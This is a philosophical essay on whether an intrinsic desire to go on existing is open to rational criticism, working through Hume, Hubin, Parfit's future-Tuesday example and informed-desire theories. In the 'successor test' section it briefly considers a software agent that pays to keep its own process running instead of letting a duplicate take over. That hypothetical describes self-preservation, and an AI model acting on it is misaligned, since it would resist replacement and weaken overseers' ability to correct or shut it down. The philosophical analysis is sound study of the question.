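# Whether an intrinsic desire to survive is open to rational criticism

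## What an intrinsic desire to survive is, and what it means to criticise one

Most people want to go on living, and most can give reasons, such as children to bring up, work to finish or years they expect to enjoy. Some may also have an intrinsic desire to survive, which is a desire to go on existing for its own sake, whatever their lives turn out to be like. Philosophers of practical reason, who study what people have reason to want and do, disagree about whether that desire can be rationally criticised. Followers of David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, think a critic can only correct the beliefs behind a desire, object to the means chosen to satisfy it, or point out that it conflicts with the person's other desires. The British philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Rationality and Reasons*, thinks rational criticism can go further, because facts about a thing can give people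 reasons to want it, or not to want it, for its own sake.

A desire is intrinsic if someone wants a thing for its own sake, and instrumental if they want it only as a means to something else. Parfit gives the example of a man who wants medical treatment only to restore his health, wants health only so that he can finish a great work of art, and wants to finish it only to win posthumous fame. If he wants the fame for its own sake, that desire is intrinsic and the others are instrumental. His desire to stay alive is also instrumental, because he would lose nothing he cared about if he could have the fame without the extra years.

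A person can want the same thing both for its own sake and as a means to something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would sleep badly otherwise. So showing that survival serves someone's other goals does not show that they want to survive only for that reason.

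It also doesn't matter how the desire began. In *Irrational Desires*, Donald Hubin (1991) calls a desire basic when no other desire now motivates it. He imagines a woman who has so often turned on a tap and enjoyed a cool drink that she comes to want to turn on taps even when she isn't thirsty. She first wanted to turn on taps in order to drink, but her desire is now basic. The desire to survive could change in the same way. A mother who wanted to live to see her children grow up may find, once they have grown, that she still wants to live and no longer needs them as a reason.

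Writers on artificial intelligence call intrinsic desires "final goals", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) does in *The Superintelligent Will*. He says that agents with human-like motives often seem to place some final value on their own survival, and that a designer could build an artificial agent that places none on it.

### Four things people call "wanting to live"

A novelist who says she wants to live may mean that she wants to finish her book. Or she may want more good experiences, such as meals, time with friends or another summer, in which case ten more years of dreamless unconsciousness would be worth nothing to her. Or she may be afraid of dying, either of the pain or of the moment itself, and people can fear that strongly without objecting to the idea of simply not waking up one morning.

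The bare desire to survive is an intrinsic desire to go on existing, whatever that existence is like and whatever else it makes possible. Someone who has it sees a point even in the ten unconscious years. The desire need not be strong, and other desires can outweigh it. She could have it and still choose death over ten years of agony, because she wants to avoid agony more.

The bare desire to survive differs from what the English philosopher Bernard Williams called a categorical desire, though the two are easily confused. Many desires are conditional on being alive, like the desire to eat whenever one is hungry, which gives nobody a reason to live until the next meal. A categorical desire is not conditional in this way, so it can settle the question for someone wondering whether to go on living. In *Williams and the Desirability of Body-Bound Immortality Revisited*, A. G. Gorman gives the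 examples of wanting to care for one's child and wanting to travel the world.

Gorman suggests thinking of categorical desires as whatever completes the sentence "I want to stay alive so that I can...". In every such sentence, staying alive is a means to something else. The bare desire to survive fits Williams's definition, since it does not take for granted that one will live, but it gives a person nothing to complete the sentence with.

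### The successor test

Williams thought that people are usually kept going by many connected projects, so losing one seldom ends their wish to live. A novelist who loses her novel, for example, still has her garden. This makes it hard to tell whether she also wants to survive for its own sake. To find out, we have to imagine all her other aims provided for at once.

Suppose a successor is going to replace an agent and would achieve all of the agent's other aims exactly as well as the agent would have. If the agent would still give something up to prevent this, it values survival for its own sake.

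The arithmetic is simple. Let *u* stand for how well the agent's other aims turn out, which is the same in both cases, *s* for the weight that it gives to its own survival, and *c* for the cost of refusing. Accepting is worth *u* and refusing is worth *u* + *s* − *c*, so the agent refuses whenever *c* is less than *s*. The most it would pay is therefore a measure of how strong the desire is. This matches the usual account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on which one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when all else is equal. (An agent could also use survival purely as a tie-breaker. It would turn down the successor if refusing were free and would never pay a penny, so a price of zero does not quite rule the desire out.)

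However, a successor cannot achieve "all other aims" if some of them involve the agent herself. The novelist may want the book to exist, but she may also want to write it herself and to enjoy her summers. If she refuses to be replaced for these reasons, she has shown only that she wants to write or to enjoy herself. A second offer can test whether she wants to exist for its own sake. The successor will take over in any case, and the novelist can either cease to exist or pay for a dreamless sleep from which she will never wake. Neither option lets her write or enjoy another summer, so if she pays for the sleep, she is paying only to exist.

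I̶n̶ most novelists one would expect the second offer to find no takers, but that is a guess about people.

A novelist who only wants the book to exist will accept the successor at once, but one who wants to be its author will refuse the successor and see no point in the second offer.

The parent is a harder case. Many parents would refuse to be replaced even if the successor would love the child as much and the child would never notice the change or suffer from it. But they may refuse because they want to be with this child themselves, or because they feel that the deception would wrong the child, and both aims are separate from survival. Only a parent who would also pay for the endless sleep, while someone else brought up the child, has shown an intrinsic desire to survive.

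The test is closer to practical with a software agent. Bostrom points out that almost any agent with a goal about the future has an instrumental reason to survive, because it can then help achieve that goal. A successor with the same goal and abilities removes that reason. He adds that software agents can make exact duplicates of themselves, so keeping one particular implementation running need not matter to them as a means. An agent whose only goal is to catalogue photographs of stars should therefore let its duplicate take over without getting anything in return. If it would give up part of the catalogue to keep its own process running, it seems to want to keep that process running for its own sake.

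Doubt about the successor is one of three things that could spoil the result. If the novelist thinks there is a one in a hundred chance that the successor will ruin the book, and the book is worth 500 to her, she will pay up to 5 to refuse even if she doesn't care about survival at all. The remedy is to make the successor more and more reliable and see how much she will still pay. Any amount she would pay once her doubt is gone needs another explanation.

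Habit can also be mistaken for an intrinsic desire to survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a woman who has a tendency to stutter but no desire to. An agent might refuse replacement in the same way, as a tic. An agent with a desire will take whatever steps it believes will get it what it wants, so one can test for a desire by making refusal require an unfamiliar action and seeing whether the agent finds it. A habit that has turned into a basic desire, like the wish to turn on taps, passes this test, as it should, because it has become an intrinsic desire.

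Someone may also pay to escape the dread of being replaced, in which case a pill against dread would serve her just as well. If she takes the pill and then accepts the successor, fear was probably behind the payment. The test is inconclusive if, as some philosophers think, a desire is just a disposition to feel pleasure when things seem to go one way and displeasure when they seem to go the other, because a strong enough pill would then remove the desire along with the dread.

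### Four kinds of criticism

A critic can object that a desire rests on a false belief. Hubin's example is a man who wants to wear a garlic necklace because he believes in vampires. Similarly, a woman who wants to live to ninety only to collect an inheritance that does not exist should lose that desire once she learns the truth. Hubin notes that this criticism applies only to derived desires. The bare desire to survive does not rest on any belief about what survival will bring, so there is no such belief to correct.

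A critic can also object to the means someone chooses to satisfy a desire. Hubin imagines a friend who wants to make money on the stock market and plans to buy shares in Megamotors, which is about to crash. Buying the shares is a bad way to satisfy her desire for money, but nothing is wrong with the desire itself. The same criticism applies to someone who wants above all to go on existing and spends his savings on a quack elixir.

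The desire may also conflict with the agent's other desires. Hubin says that wanting to watch the late show every night can be irrational if it keeps you from things that matter more to you. A desire to survive could do the same to a man so anxious to stay alive that he never leaves the house and loses friendships he values more than safety. He has a reason to weaken the desire or get rid of it. But on the Humean view that Hubin defends, as long as the man has the desire, it still counts in favour of whatever would satisfy it, even though his other desires outweigh it.

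Finally, a critic can say that the object of the desire is not worth wanting. This criticism could apply even to someone who has no false beliefs, chooses good means and has desires that fit together. It is the only one of these criticisms that philosophers dispute in principle. Hubin rejects it, as does anyone who accepts Hume's view that no basic desire is contrary to reason. Parfit accepts it, and he uses the example of indifference to future Tuesdays to argue that it sometimes succeeds.

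This is a separate question from whether the desire is useful to have. Parfit calls a reason for a desire "object-given" when it comes from facts about what someone wants, and "state-given" when it comes from facts about their wanting it. Suppose you know that someone will torture you tomorrow. You might be better off wanting the torture, because you could then look forward to it. That gives you a reason to make yourself want it, if you can, but it doesn't make torture worth wanting. Similarly, a strong wish to survive may make a climber check her ropes. That makes the wish useful, but it doesn't settle whether surviving is worth wanting for its own sake.

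Parfit also thinks that some desires, such as hunger, thirst and the plain urge to sleep, are neither rational nor irrational, and that the same is true of liking or disliking a sensation one is having now. If the desire to survive were an urge of this sort, it would be exempt from rational criticism on his view. It plausibly is one when it makes a person leap back from a passing car, but much less plausibly when it guides her plans for the next thirty years. It then looks more like a preference between two possible futures, and Parfit holds that such preferences are open to criticism.

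### Reasons, rationality and morality

What a critic of the desire is claiming depends partly on the distinction between reasons and rationality. A reason, in Parfit's sense, is a fact that counts in favour of wanting or doing something. Rationality is a matter of responding well to what one believes the facts to be. Parfit imagines a hotel guest who wrongly thinks the building is burning. Leaping from the window into a canal may be rational for her, though she has no reason to do it. Conversely, if a dangerous treatment would save your life but you do not know that it would, taking it would be irrational, though it is what you have most reason to do.

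Hubin makes a similar distinction when he discusses whether his friend should buy some shares. Buying them is rational given her beliefs, but some of those beliefs are false. A good adviser would start from the same aims, replace the false beliefs with true ones, and tell her not to buy.

For the bare desire to survive, what people have reason to want and what it is rational for them to want are mostly the same. Parfit holds that the two coincide when people know the relevant facts. He also says that the beliefs that matter here are non-normative ones, which are about how things are rather than what is worth wanting. So on his view, if a well-informed person has no reason to want to survive, being convinced that survival is valuable does not make her desire rational.

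Moral criticism is separate from rational criticism. We can say that a man who pushes a stranger out of the last lifeboat seat has done something wrong without faulting his reasoning or his wish to live. Some theories do connect the two. Parfit mentions a form of consequentialism on which moral reasons rationally override all others, so that each person has most reason to want whatever would be impartially best for everyone. Most of the other theories he describes do not require people to be impartial, and on those a desire to survive can be perfectly rational even when it leads someone to do wrong.

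Here "irrational" means open to rational criticism to some degree. In its stronger sense, the word is too harsh for most desires that can be criticised in this way. Parfit compares it to "wicked", which also sits at one extreme of a range. Just as many acts are open to moral criticism without being wicked, many desires are open to rational criticism without being crazy. Hardly anyone thinks that a person who wants to go on existing is out of her mind. The question is whether she is making some smaller mistake, in a desire she may never have examined.

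## Hume's view that reason cannot fault a basic desire

Hume would say that a woman who wants to go on existing for its own sake is making no mistake. He argues for this in a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) about what moves people to act. There he attacks the old idea that reason and passion compete for control of a person and that reason ought to win. By "passion" he means desires as well as emotions such as anger and fear. He sets out to show that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion (Hume Texts Online).

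### The argument in the *Treatise*

Hume argues that people use reason either to work out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or to find out what causes what, and that neither gives anyone a motive by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and he would have no motive to do so if he cared about nothing that depended on the total. Similarly, learning that one thing causes another moves us only if we already care about one of them. Hume infers that reason alone cannot motivate us. He thinks only an opposing motive could hold back a passion, so he concludes that reason cannot do that either. He therefore writes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

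But a desire could be unreasonable even if reason had no power to stop it. Hume therefore gives another argument, which bears directly on whether a desire can be irrational:

1. Something can be contrary to reason only if it conflicts with the truth, as a false belief does.
2. Only something that represents the world can conflict with the truth.
3. A passion represents nothing.
4. So a passion cannot be contrary to reason.

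Hume supports the third step by calling a passion an "original existence". A belief, by contrast, is like a copy, which may or may not match the original. He says that being angry no more refers to anything else than being thirsty, sick, or more than five foot high does. A person's height can't be mistaken, and he thinks her anger can't be either.

He then explains why people call passions unreasonable anyway. Passions often come with judgements about what exists or which means will work, and these judgements can be false. A man who misreads a hospital letter may spend the night terrified of an illness he does not have. Hume allows us to call the man's fear unreasonable, but he thinks the fault lies in the judgement. The bare desire to survive rests on no such judgement, so a critic has nothing to correct.

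Hume mentions the desire to live in the same section. He says that some desires are so calm that we hardly feel them and know them mainly by their effects. These include "instincts originally implanted in our natures", such as benevolence, resentment, "the love of life" and kindness to children. He lists these separately from the general appetite for good, so he does not seem to think that we love life only for the good things in it. He doesn't say whether the love of life, like the bare desire to survive, extends to an existence with nothing in it.

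Hume mentions calm desires because people mistake them for reason. Someone in immediate danger feels a violent fear, which nobody would confuse with reasoning. But a woman who quietly hopes to live to ninety, and arranges her savings and diet accordingly, may well think that this desire comes from reason. According to Hume, she is following an instinct that seems reasonable to her only because it is calm.

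It follows that lacking the desire is not contrary to reason either. In his most famous examples, Hume says it would not be contrary to reason for him to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or to choose his own total ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness. He says the same about preferring what he admits is his lesser good to his greater good.

Suppose two people can buy the endless dreamless sleep from the successor test. One would give her life savings for it and the other would pay nothing. If neither has a false belief, Hume can't fault or commend either of them, since he says that in such cases the understanding "can neither justify nor condemn" the passion. This makes his view a weak defence of the desire to survive, because it supports wanting to live no more than it supports not caring whether one lives.

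Hume claims that a passion no more represents something than being five foot high does. This is hard to accept, because a desire to survive is about something. In *Was Hume a Humean?*, Elijah Millgram (1995) suggests that the claim comes from Hume's theory that mental states represent things by resembling them, as pictures do. Someone who rejects that theory needs another reason to accept the claim. Millgram also asks why a mental state could not both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions seem to do.

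Modern Humeans usually say instead that a desire has an object but does not represent the world as being any particular way. If a woman dies this year, her belief that she would be alive next year was false, but her desire to be alive next year was only unfulfilled. This seems right, and it gives Humeans most of what they need from the third step.

The first step is more doubtful, because it assumes that reason is only about truth and falsity. Parfit objected in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Hubin, who sides with Hume, agrees that the argument fails here. He imagines a gambler who cares only about winning and knows that each result is independent of the last, but still bets as though past results affected the next one. The gambler has no false belief but is plainly betting irrationally. So a bet can be contrary to reason without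 misrepresenting anything, and Hume has not shown that a desire can't be.

### What would make a desire irrational in itself

Hubin thinks Hume was right about desires, and he starts with what a critic would have to prove. To show that a desire is intrinsically irrational, the critic must find a fault in it that does not depend on anything outside it, including the person's beliefs and her other desires. The fault must also affect what she has reason to do. Hubin asks whether any desire that it is logically possible to satisfy could be "rationally impotent", meaning that it gives its owner no reason to satisfy it.

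Suppose that a woman wants the endless sleep and that accepting it would frustrate none of her other desires. If her desire is rationally impotent, she has no reason to accept. On Hubin's view she does have a reason, and the critic has to explain why she does not. He leaves open whether a desire could be irrational in a milder way, so that it gives a weaker reason than it otherwise would. Someone who thinks that the woman is making a small mistake may mean only that her desire is irrational in this milder way.

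One possible criticism is that the desire makes no sense. The philosopher Richard Norman, borrowing an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, says that wanting a saucer of mud is unintelligible unless we can say what is desirable about having it. Wanting to spend ten years unconscious can seem just as odd, because there is nothing the person wants it for.

Hubin thinks this objection conflates several complaints. We may not know exactly what the person wants, for instance whether she wants to own the mud or to hold it, but she could tell us. We may be unable to imagine wanting it ourselves, but that doesn't affect whether she has a reason to get it. Or we may mean that nothing further justifies her desire, and in that sense every basic desire is unintelligible, including the desire to avoid pain. Human physiology and psychology explain why nearly everyone wants to avoid pain, and could presumably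 explain why most people want to live, but explaining a desire doesn't justify it.

A critic could say instead that existing is not worth wanting for its own sake. Hubin accepts that things can be worth wanting by some standard, such as a moral, aesthetic or prudential one. But he points out that, for any consistent set of desires, it is easy to construct one standard that they meet and another that they fail. For example, a desire for ten unconscious years is a desire for something worthless if only experiences have value, but there is nothing wrong with it if being alive has value in itself. The critic has to show that reason requires everyone, including the person she is criticising, to use her standard.

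Hubin thinks that even if a critic found the true standard for what is worth wanting, she would have shown only that the desire was mistaken. He compares desires with beliefs. People can hold false beliefs through no fault of their own, and a belief is irrational in itself only if an ideally rational person would reject it whatever her evidence. Similarly, someone who wants existence for its own sake might be wrong about what is worth wanting without being irrational.

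Hubin asks a great deal of the critic, and it isn't clear that the standards we already accept would pass his test. Most of us think beliefs should fit the evidence, but we could hardly prove this to someone who gave evidence no weight. Hubin says the Humean view is plausible to begin with, so its opponents have to put forward a theory on which some desires are irrational in themselves. He examines three such theories, including Parfit's argument from indifference to future Tuesdays, and finds that none works. He doesn't claim to have shown that no desire could be irrational in itself.

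### The rule about means

Humeans themselves rely on the standard that people should take the means to their ends. Imagine a man who wants above all to stay alive. He knows that a pill on his table would save him and he has no objection to taking it, but he leaves it there. Almost everyone would call him irrational, but he has no false belief about the pill, and it is hard to see how Hume could fault him.

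Millgram argues that Hume did not believe in practical reasoning of any kind, including reasoning about means to ends. This differs from the view philosophers usually call Humean, which is that the only practical reasoning is about means to ends. In Millgram's example, a man wants a persimmon and works out that there is one on top of the refrigerator, but feels no desire to fetch it. As Millgram reads Hume, the man has made no mistake.

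Hume does say that our passions yield as soon as we see that a belief behind them is false or that our means are insufficient. But on Millgram's reading, Hume is describing how people are built, not claiming that they would be irrational if they were built differently. Hume also says that a passion can be unreasonable when we choose insufficient means, but Hubin notes that Hume adds in the same sentence that we "deceive ourselves" about causes and effects. The man with the pill is under no such illusion, so this criticism does not apply to him.

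Few Humeans want to follow Hume this far. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Christine Korsgaard (1997) argues that they can't keep the rule that we ought to take the means to our ends without giving up their view of reason. She asks how a Humean can tell what someone wants most. If it is whatever he goes for, then the man who leaves the pill must have wanted something else more, perhaps to stay in his chair. Nobody could then break the rule, and she thinks such a rule cannot guide anyone. So the Humean has to distinguish what the man really wants from what he does, and then say that he *ought* to pursue what he really wants. But this "ought" does not come from any of his desires. It looks like a requirement of reason itself, and Humeans deny that there are any. Korsgaard concludes that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless there are also principles that direct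 us to adopt certain ends.

If she is right, anyone who criticises the man with the pill has already accepted that reason has some authority over ends. Reason might then have some authority over the desire to survive.

Donald Hubin (2001) says in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* that Humeans can easily avoid treating everything a person does as what she wants most. He thinks a person's ends are what she values for its own sake, and these can differ both from what she does and from what she is trying to do. He imagines a woman, Amelia, who keeps the peace with her overbearing mother in the hope of a healthier relationship, but only standing up to her mother would achieve that. Her end gives her a reason to stop keeping the peace, even though she hasn't realised it.

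It is harder to say why anyone's ends should give them reasons at all. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man with a strange tendency to turn on any radio he sees that is off. Quinn could not see how this tendency gave the man even a slight reason to turn on radios. One could raise the same doubt about a tendency to keep oneself in existence. Hubin agrees that a mere tendency gives nobody a reason, and says that no Humean he knows of has claimed otherwise, since wanting or valuing something involves more than being disposed to bring it about. But he recognizes that this reply is not enough, because a critic can still ask why whatever the Humean adds to the tendency should give anyone a reason.

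His answer comes from the philosophy of law. A parking fine may be valid because a by-law authorises it, and the by-law may be valid because a statute authorises it. This chain has to end somewhere, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart said that it ends at a "rule of recognition", which sets the tests for what counts as law in that society. Hart thought that people simply accept this rule, and that it made no sense to ask whether the rule was itself valid. It would be like asking whether the metre bar in Paris, the ultimate test of measurements in metres, was itself correct.

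Hubin says a person's ultimate ends work in a similar way. An action is "rationally advisable" for someone if it serves those ends, but the ends themselves are just facts about her psychology, neither advisable nor inadvisable. So when a Humean says the man has a reason to take the pill, she means that taking it would serve what he values, and she does not need a further principle that he ought to pursue it.

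This reply makes the Humean view consistent, but it also means that reasons of this kind don't settle what anyone should do. Hubin says that he would urge people with Nazi values to act against the reasons they have in this sense. A critic of the desire to survive could therefore agree with everything he says about advisability and explain that she was asking whether existing is worth wanting. Hubin would answer that this is a legitimate question, but not one about what is rationally advisable. They would then disagree partly about which criticisms to call "rational", and the comparison with law doesn't settle that.

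Humeans could also follow Stephen Finlay, who denies in *Against All Reason?* (2023) that any norm independent of our desires requires us to take the means to our ends. If he is right, Korsgaard has found nothing that Humeans need to explain. The man's friends can still tell him that he is about to lose what he most wants, but they can't add that he is breaking a rule of reason. This view is closer to Hume as Millgram reads him, but it is harder to believe, because the man does seem to have made some mistake.

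### Putting the desire through full information

Many philosophers sympathetic to Hume would like to criticise more desires than his view allows. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit distinguishes three versions of what he calls the Present-aim Theory, on which a person's reasons depend on what she wants now. On the Instrumental version, she has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil her present desires. On the Deliberative version, her reasons depend on what she would want if she knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and was free from distorting influences. The Critical version adds that some desires are irrational in themselves and that others may be rationally required.

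The Deliberative version is an informed-desire view, and philosophers have described the deliberation in different ways. To see what difference this makes, suppose the novelist has paid for the endless sleep, showing that she wants existence for its own sake.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), calls his procedure "cognitive psychotherapy". The novelist would repeatedly bring the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable times. Nobody would praise her, pressure her or tell her what is good. Her desire is rational if it would last through this process and irrational if it would fade. Any new desire that the process would produce is also rational. Brandt thought that people learn many of their desires by association, much as a child comes to fear dogs after a bite, and that repeated exposure to the facts can undo this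 learning.

He lists four ways people come to have mistaken desires. A desire may depend on a false belief. A person may pick up a desire from her parents or culture that her own experience of its object would never have produced. She may generalise from an untypical example. Or she may want something too much because she once had to go without it.

The novelist's desire could have come about in several ways, and in each case going over the facts might weaken it. She may imagine death as a restful sleep, although she will never feel rested. Adults may have frightened her as a child with stories about nothingness, or she may have watched one terrible death and thought of every death in the same way since. Or a long childhood illness may have made staying alive seem more important than anything else.

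But if she was born with the desire, as Hume thought we are with the love of life, there may be nothing to undo. She might think carefully about dreamless sleep every morning for a year and still want it. Her desire would then be rational by Brandt's definition. A friend couldn't object that such an existence is worthless, because Brandt's procedure admits only facts, not value judgements.

Hubin objects that Brandt asks only whether the facts would remove a desire, when what matters is whether they *should*. Someone who enjoys tripe might lose her appetite if she vividly imagined where it comes from. Hubin thinks that if she is merely squeamish, she still has a reason to eat the tripe she now wants. He returns to the example in a later paper, *Desires, Whims and Values*, where he calls the desires that such a process wrongly removes "truants" and those it wrongly creates "counterfeits".

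Vividly imagining the facts could easily remove a desire to survive or create one. A novelist who wants to survive even in an endless sleep may lose that desire out of disgust when she pictures years of feeding tubes and bedsores. Someone else, who had no wish to exist for its own sake, may acquire one after vividly picturing her own corpse. It is hard to believe that either has corrected a mistake. Hubin also points out that the result might depend on the order in which the person considered the facts, in which case we would learn little about the desire from it.

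Brandt thinks people should care about the result because most of us would rather have rational desires, and irrational ones are likely to make us less happy. But he admits that this argument has no force for someone who doesn't mind the conflict and isn't interested in happiness.

Bernard Williams argues in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that a person has a reason to do something only if she could decide to do it by deliberating soundly from motives she already has. He counts loyalties, projects and emotional habits among these motives, as well as desires. In deliberating, she can correct her false beliefs and find means to her ends. She can also weigh one aim against another, or work out what would count as achieving a vague one, such as having an entertaining evening. She may gain or lose a desire by imagining what satisfying it would involve.

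Deliberation of this kind could change the novelist's mind. She might realise that she wanted to survive so that she could be there for her daughter, which she can't do while asleep. Or she might imagine the endless sleep properly and find that she no longer cares about it. But if she still wants it, her desire is one of the motives from which her deliberation starts. Telling her that such an existence is pointless won't change her mind unless the remark bears on something else she cares about.

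Williams accepts that the same is true of someone who lacks the desire. He considers a man who needs medicine but persistently denies any interest in preserving his health. Williams says the man has no reason, in this sense, to take the medicine if he has no false belief and could not come to care about his health by deliberating from his other motives. Williams thus reaches Hume's symmetrical result, although he allows the man far more ways to change his mind than Hume did.

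In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith says that a fully rational person would also try, when deliberating, to make her desires as coherent and unified as possible. We do something similar with beliefs when we look for a general principle that explains our particular judgements, and then give up any that do not fit. Similarly, a person may acquire a more general desire because it makes sense of her specific ones, or drop a specific desire because nothing else she wants supports it.

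This poses a problem for the novelist. Suppose she sees no point in keeping a stranger alive if he will never wake, and would not have wanted it for her own brother. Her desire to spend for ever in the same condition then doesn't fit with what she wants for other people. She could make her desires more unified by giving it up, or by coming to value everyone's existence, conscious or not. In the second case, she would keep the desire and start to worry about the stranger. Smith's test doesn't obviously favour either change.

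Nor does it threaten a being whose only desire is to survive, because that being's desires could hardly be more unified. Smith might say that such a being is not fully rational, since he thinks that all fully rational agents would come to have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. He accepts that if they would not, there are no reasons of the kind he describes. But he would have to show that deliberation would lead this being to want something else, and it has no other desires that could lead it there.

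### Why the informed desire should count

Parfit poses a dilemma for defenders of the Deliberative version. Suppose a defender says that nobody who knew the facts and was thinking clearly would want the endless sleep. If "thinking clearly" partly means not wanting worthless things, this is true by definition, but the defender has then judged the desire by its object, as the Critical version allows, and has only hidden that judgement in his description of clear thinking. If the phrase means something like being calm, attentive and consistent, he is making a psychological prediction, which may be wrong. If the novelist still wants the sleep after calm and careful thought, the defender has no criticism left to make.

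This is a serious problem for someone who wants informed deliberation to rule out every desire that seems irrational, but less of a problem for someone willing to accept whatever desires come out of it. Brandt can say that whether the novelist's desire would last is a question for psychologists, and that if it would last, there is nothing wrong with it. The problem is harder for Smith, because he has to explain why unified desires are more rational than a mixed collection without assuming that the desires he wants to exclude are bad.

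In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asks why the desires we would have in ideal conditions should have any authority over us. We trust a thermometer more when it is in working order because there is a temperature for it to measure. Similarly, someone who thinks that things are worth wanting independently of our desires can say that a person who knows the facts is better placed to see what is worth wanting. But most informed-desire theorists do not believe in any such independent value. If desires matter just because they are ours, the ones we actually have seem more ours than the ones we would have after a year of cognitive psychotherapy. These philosophers therefore seem to idealise only because they don't like what our actual desires imply.

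David Sobel, who defends the view that reasons depend on our attitudes, thinks there is a better explanation of why information matters. In *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, he says that it affects what our desires are really for. If a man wants to try a dish that he wrongly imagines to be sweet, his desire is partly for a sweetness the dish doesn't have. When someone knows what a thing is like and wants it for its own sake, her desire is more fully for the thing itself. Sobel thinks this is why we usually defer to people on matters of taste. Someone who has tried two whiskies knows what each is like, so her preference is for the whiskies as they really are.

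This also suggests an answer to Hubin's tripe example. If the woman wants tripe for its taste, only facts about its taste matter, and it makes no difference that thinking about where it came from would make her sick. Similarly, the novelist need not dwell on feeding tubes and bedsores, because she wants to exist, and they are not part of existing.

But it isn't obvious how Sobel's account would apply to the endless sleep, since there is nothing it is like to be in it. The novelist can't sample it as she could a whisky, and she doesn't need to, because she wants to exist whatever it is like. All she can do is stop imagining that it will be restful, or that some part of her will be there to notice it. Once she has done that, she knows what the sleep involves, and if she still wants it, Sobel's explanation gives no grounds for discounting her desire.

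## Parfit's argument from indifference to future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit tries to refute Hume's followers with an imaginary man. The man is a hedonist who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be. He cares equally about every part of it except the Tuesdays. During a Tuesday, he minds what is happening to him as much as anyone would, but he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. If a surgeon offers him a very painful operation next Tuesday or a much less painful one next Wednesday, he chooses Tuesday. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday Indifference.

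Parfit rules out every false belief that might explain the choice. The man knows that the operation will hurt much more on Tuesday, and he agrees that the person on the operating table will be just as much him. He has no strange theory of time, and he knows that Tuesday is only part of a conventional calendar and that its name is arbitrary and comes from a false religion. Nor does he hold any other belief that might help to justify his indifference, which Parfit calls "a bare fact" about him.

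The man therefore seems safe from the criticisms that Hume allows. His beliefs are all true, and booking the operation for Tuesday is an effective way to avoid pain on Wednesday. Asking him to think carefully about the facts may not help, since he already knows them and is unmoved by them.

### The argument step by step

Parfit's reasoning runs as follows:

1. Offered agony on Tuesday or mild pain on Wednesday, the man prefers the agony, and his only ground is that it will come on a Tuesday.
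2. The fact that a pain will come on a Tuesday is no reason to prefer it.
3. So he prefers the worse of two pains for no reason.
4. It is irrational to prefer the worse of two pains for no reason.
5. So his preference is irrational.
6. His preference does not rest on a false belief.
7. So a preference can be irrational without resting on a false belief.

Steps 1 and 6 are part of the story, so a Humean has to reject step 2 or step 4. Someone who thinks that all reasons come from present desires will say that the man has a reason for his choice and has chosen well, because he wants to avoid pain on Wednesday and has no desire that agony on Tuesday would frustrate.

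Parfit supports step 4 only by describing the man and expecting readers to agree that something is wrong with him. Most people probably do agree, and that counts against a theory on which the man has made no mistake. But the example won't persuade everyone. A philosopher who agrees with Hume that choosing total ruin for a stranger's sake is not contrary to reason can presumably say the same of the man's indifference to future Tuesdays.

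Parfit adds that an irrational desire can indirectly give someone a reason to act, even if it gives her none directly. A woman with claustrophobia who is stuck in a lift may know that she is in no danger. Her desire to escape may be irrational, but it makes her hate being in the lift, and that gives her a reason to get out. Similarly, a woman whose wish to go on existing made her miserable whenever she thought about death would have a reason to relieve that misery, even if the wish were irrational.

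### Preferring the worse pain

Parfit explains the man's fault in two ways, and one can apply without the other. The first is that the man prefers something worse and has no reason to. Parfit holds that it is irrational to want what is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want what is worth avoiding.

A desire can have this fault even if it doesn't distinguish between days. Parfit also imagines someone who just wants to suffer great pain at some time in the future. Unlike a masochist, this person knows that he won't enjoy the pain, feel less guilty because of it or gain anything else from it. He wants sensations that he will intensely dislike and very much want to stop. Most of us would think this desire irrational, even if he doesn't care which day the pain comes.

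Parfit thinks that choosing the worse of two pains need not be irrational if the person has a reason for it. People may want to do penance or to toughen themselves for later ordeals. They may think that sticking to a hard choice strengthens the will, or that great suffering brings wisdom. But the man with the Tuesday operation has no such reason, because he isn't trying to achieve anything by suffering.

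Parfit exempts likes and dislikes from rational criticism, even odd ones. Many people, for example, hate the sound of squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar squeaks. He allows criticism at what he calls the secondary level, where people choose between possible pains. A woman who finds chalk worse than a dentist's drill makes no mistake in disliking it more, but she would make one if she had to endure one of them and chose the chalk for no reason. So if nothing hurt the man on Tuesdays, Parfit would not criticize his choice of operation.

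### Drawing an arbitrary line

The man also treats similar pains differently because they fall on different days. Parfit calls a pain's date a "purely positional" property. The date has no bearing on how bad the pain will be.

Nobody has this bizarre attitude, but Parfit defends asking whether it is irrational by comparing it with cruder versions of attitudes that people do have. Most of us care more about the near future than the distant future, and some philosophers think this is irrational. Parfit imagines a man with an unusual form of this bias, who cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that.

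This man has to choose between two weeks of pain eleven months from now and three weeks of equally bad pain thirteen months from now. He counts the two weeks in full because they fall within the next year, but he counts the three weeks at half, as if they were only one and a half. He therefore chooses the three weeks, and his only reason is that they are more than a year away. Parfit thinks someone might defend caring less about pain the further away it is, but it is hard to see why a pain should matter half as much because it will come after 53 weeks instead of 52.

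The man will also change his mind. Two months later, the shorter ordeal would be nine months away and the longer one eleven. Both will then count in full, with weights of 2 and 3, so he will wish he had chosen the shorter one. A Humean can point out that his preferences will conflict over time, but the man could agree and say that he now prefers the longer ordeal.

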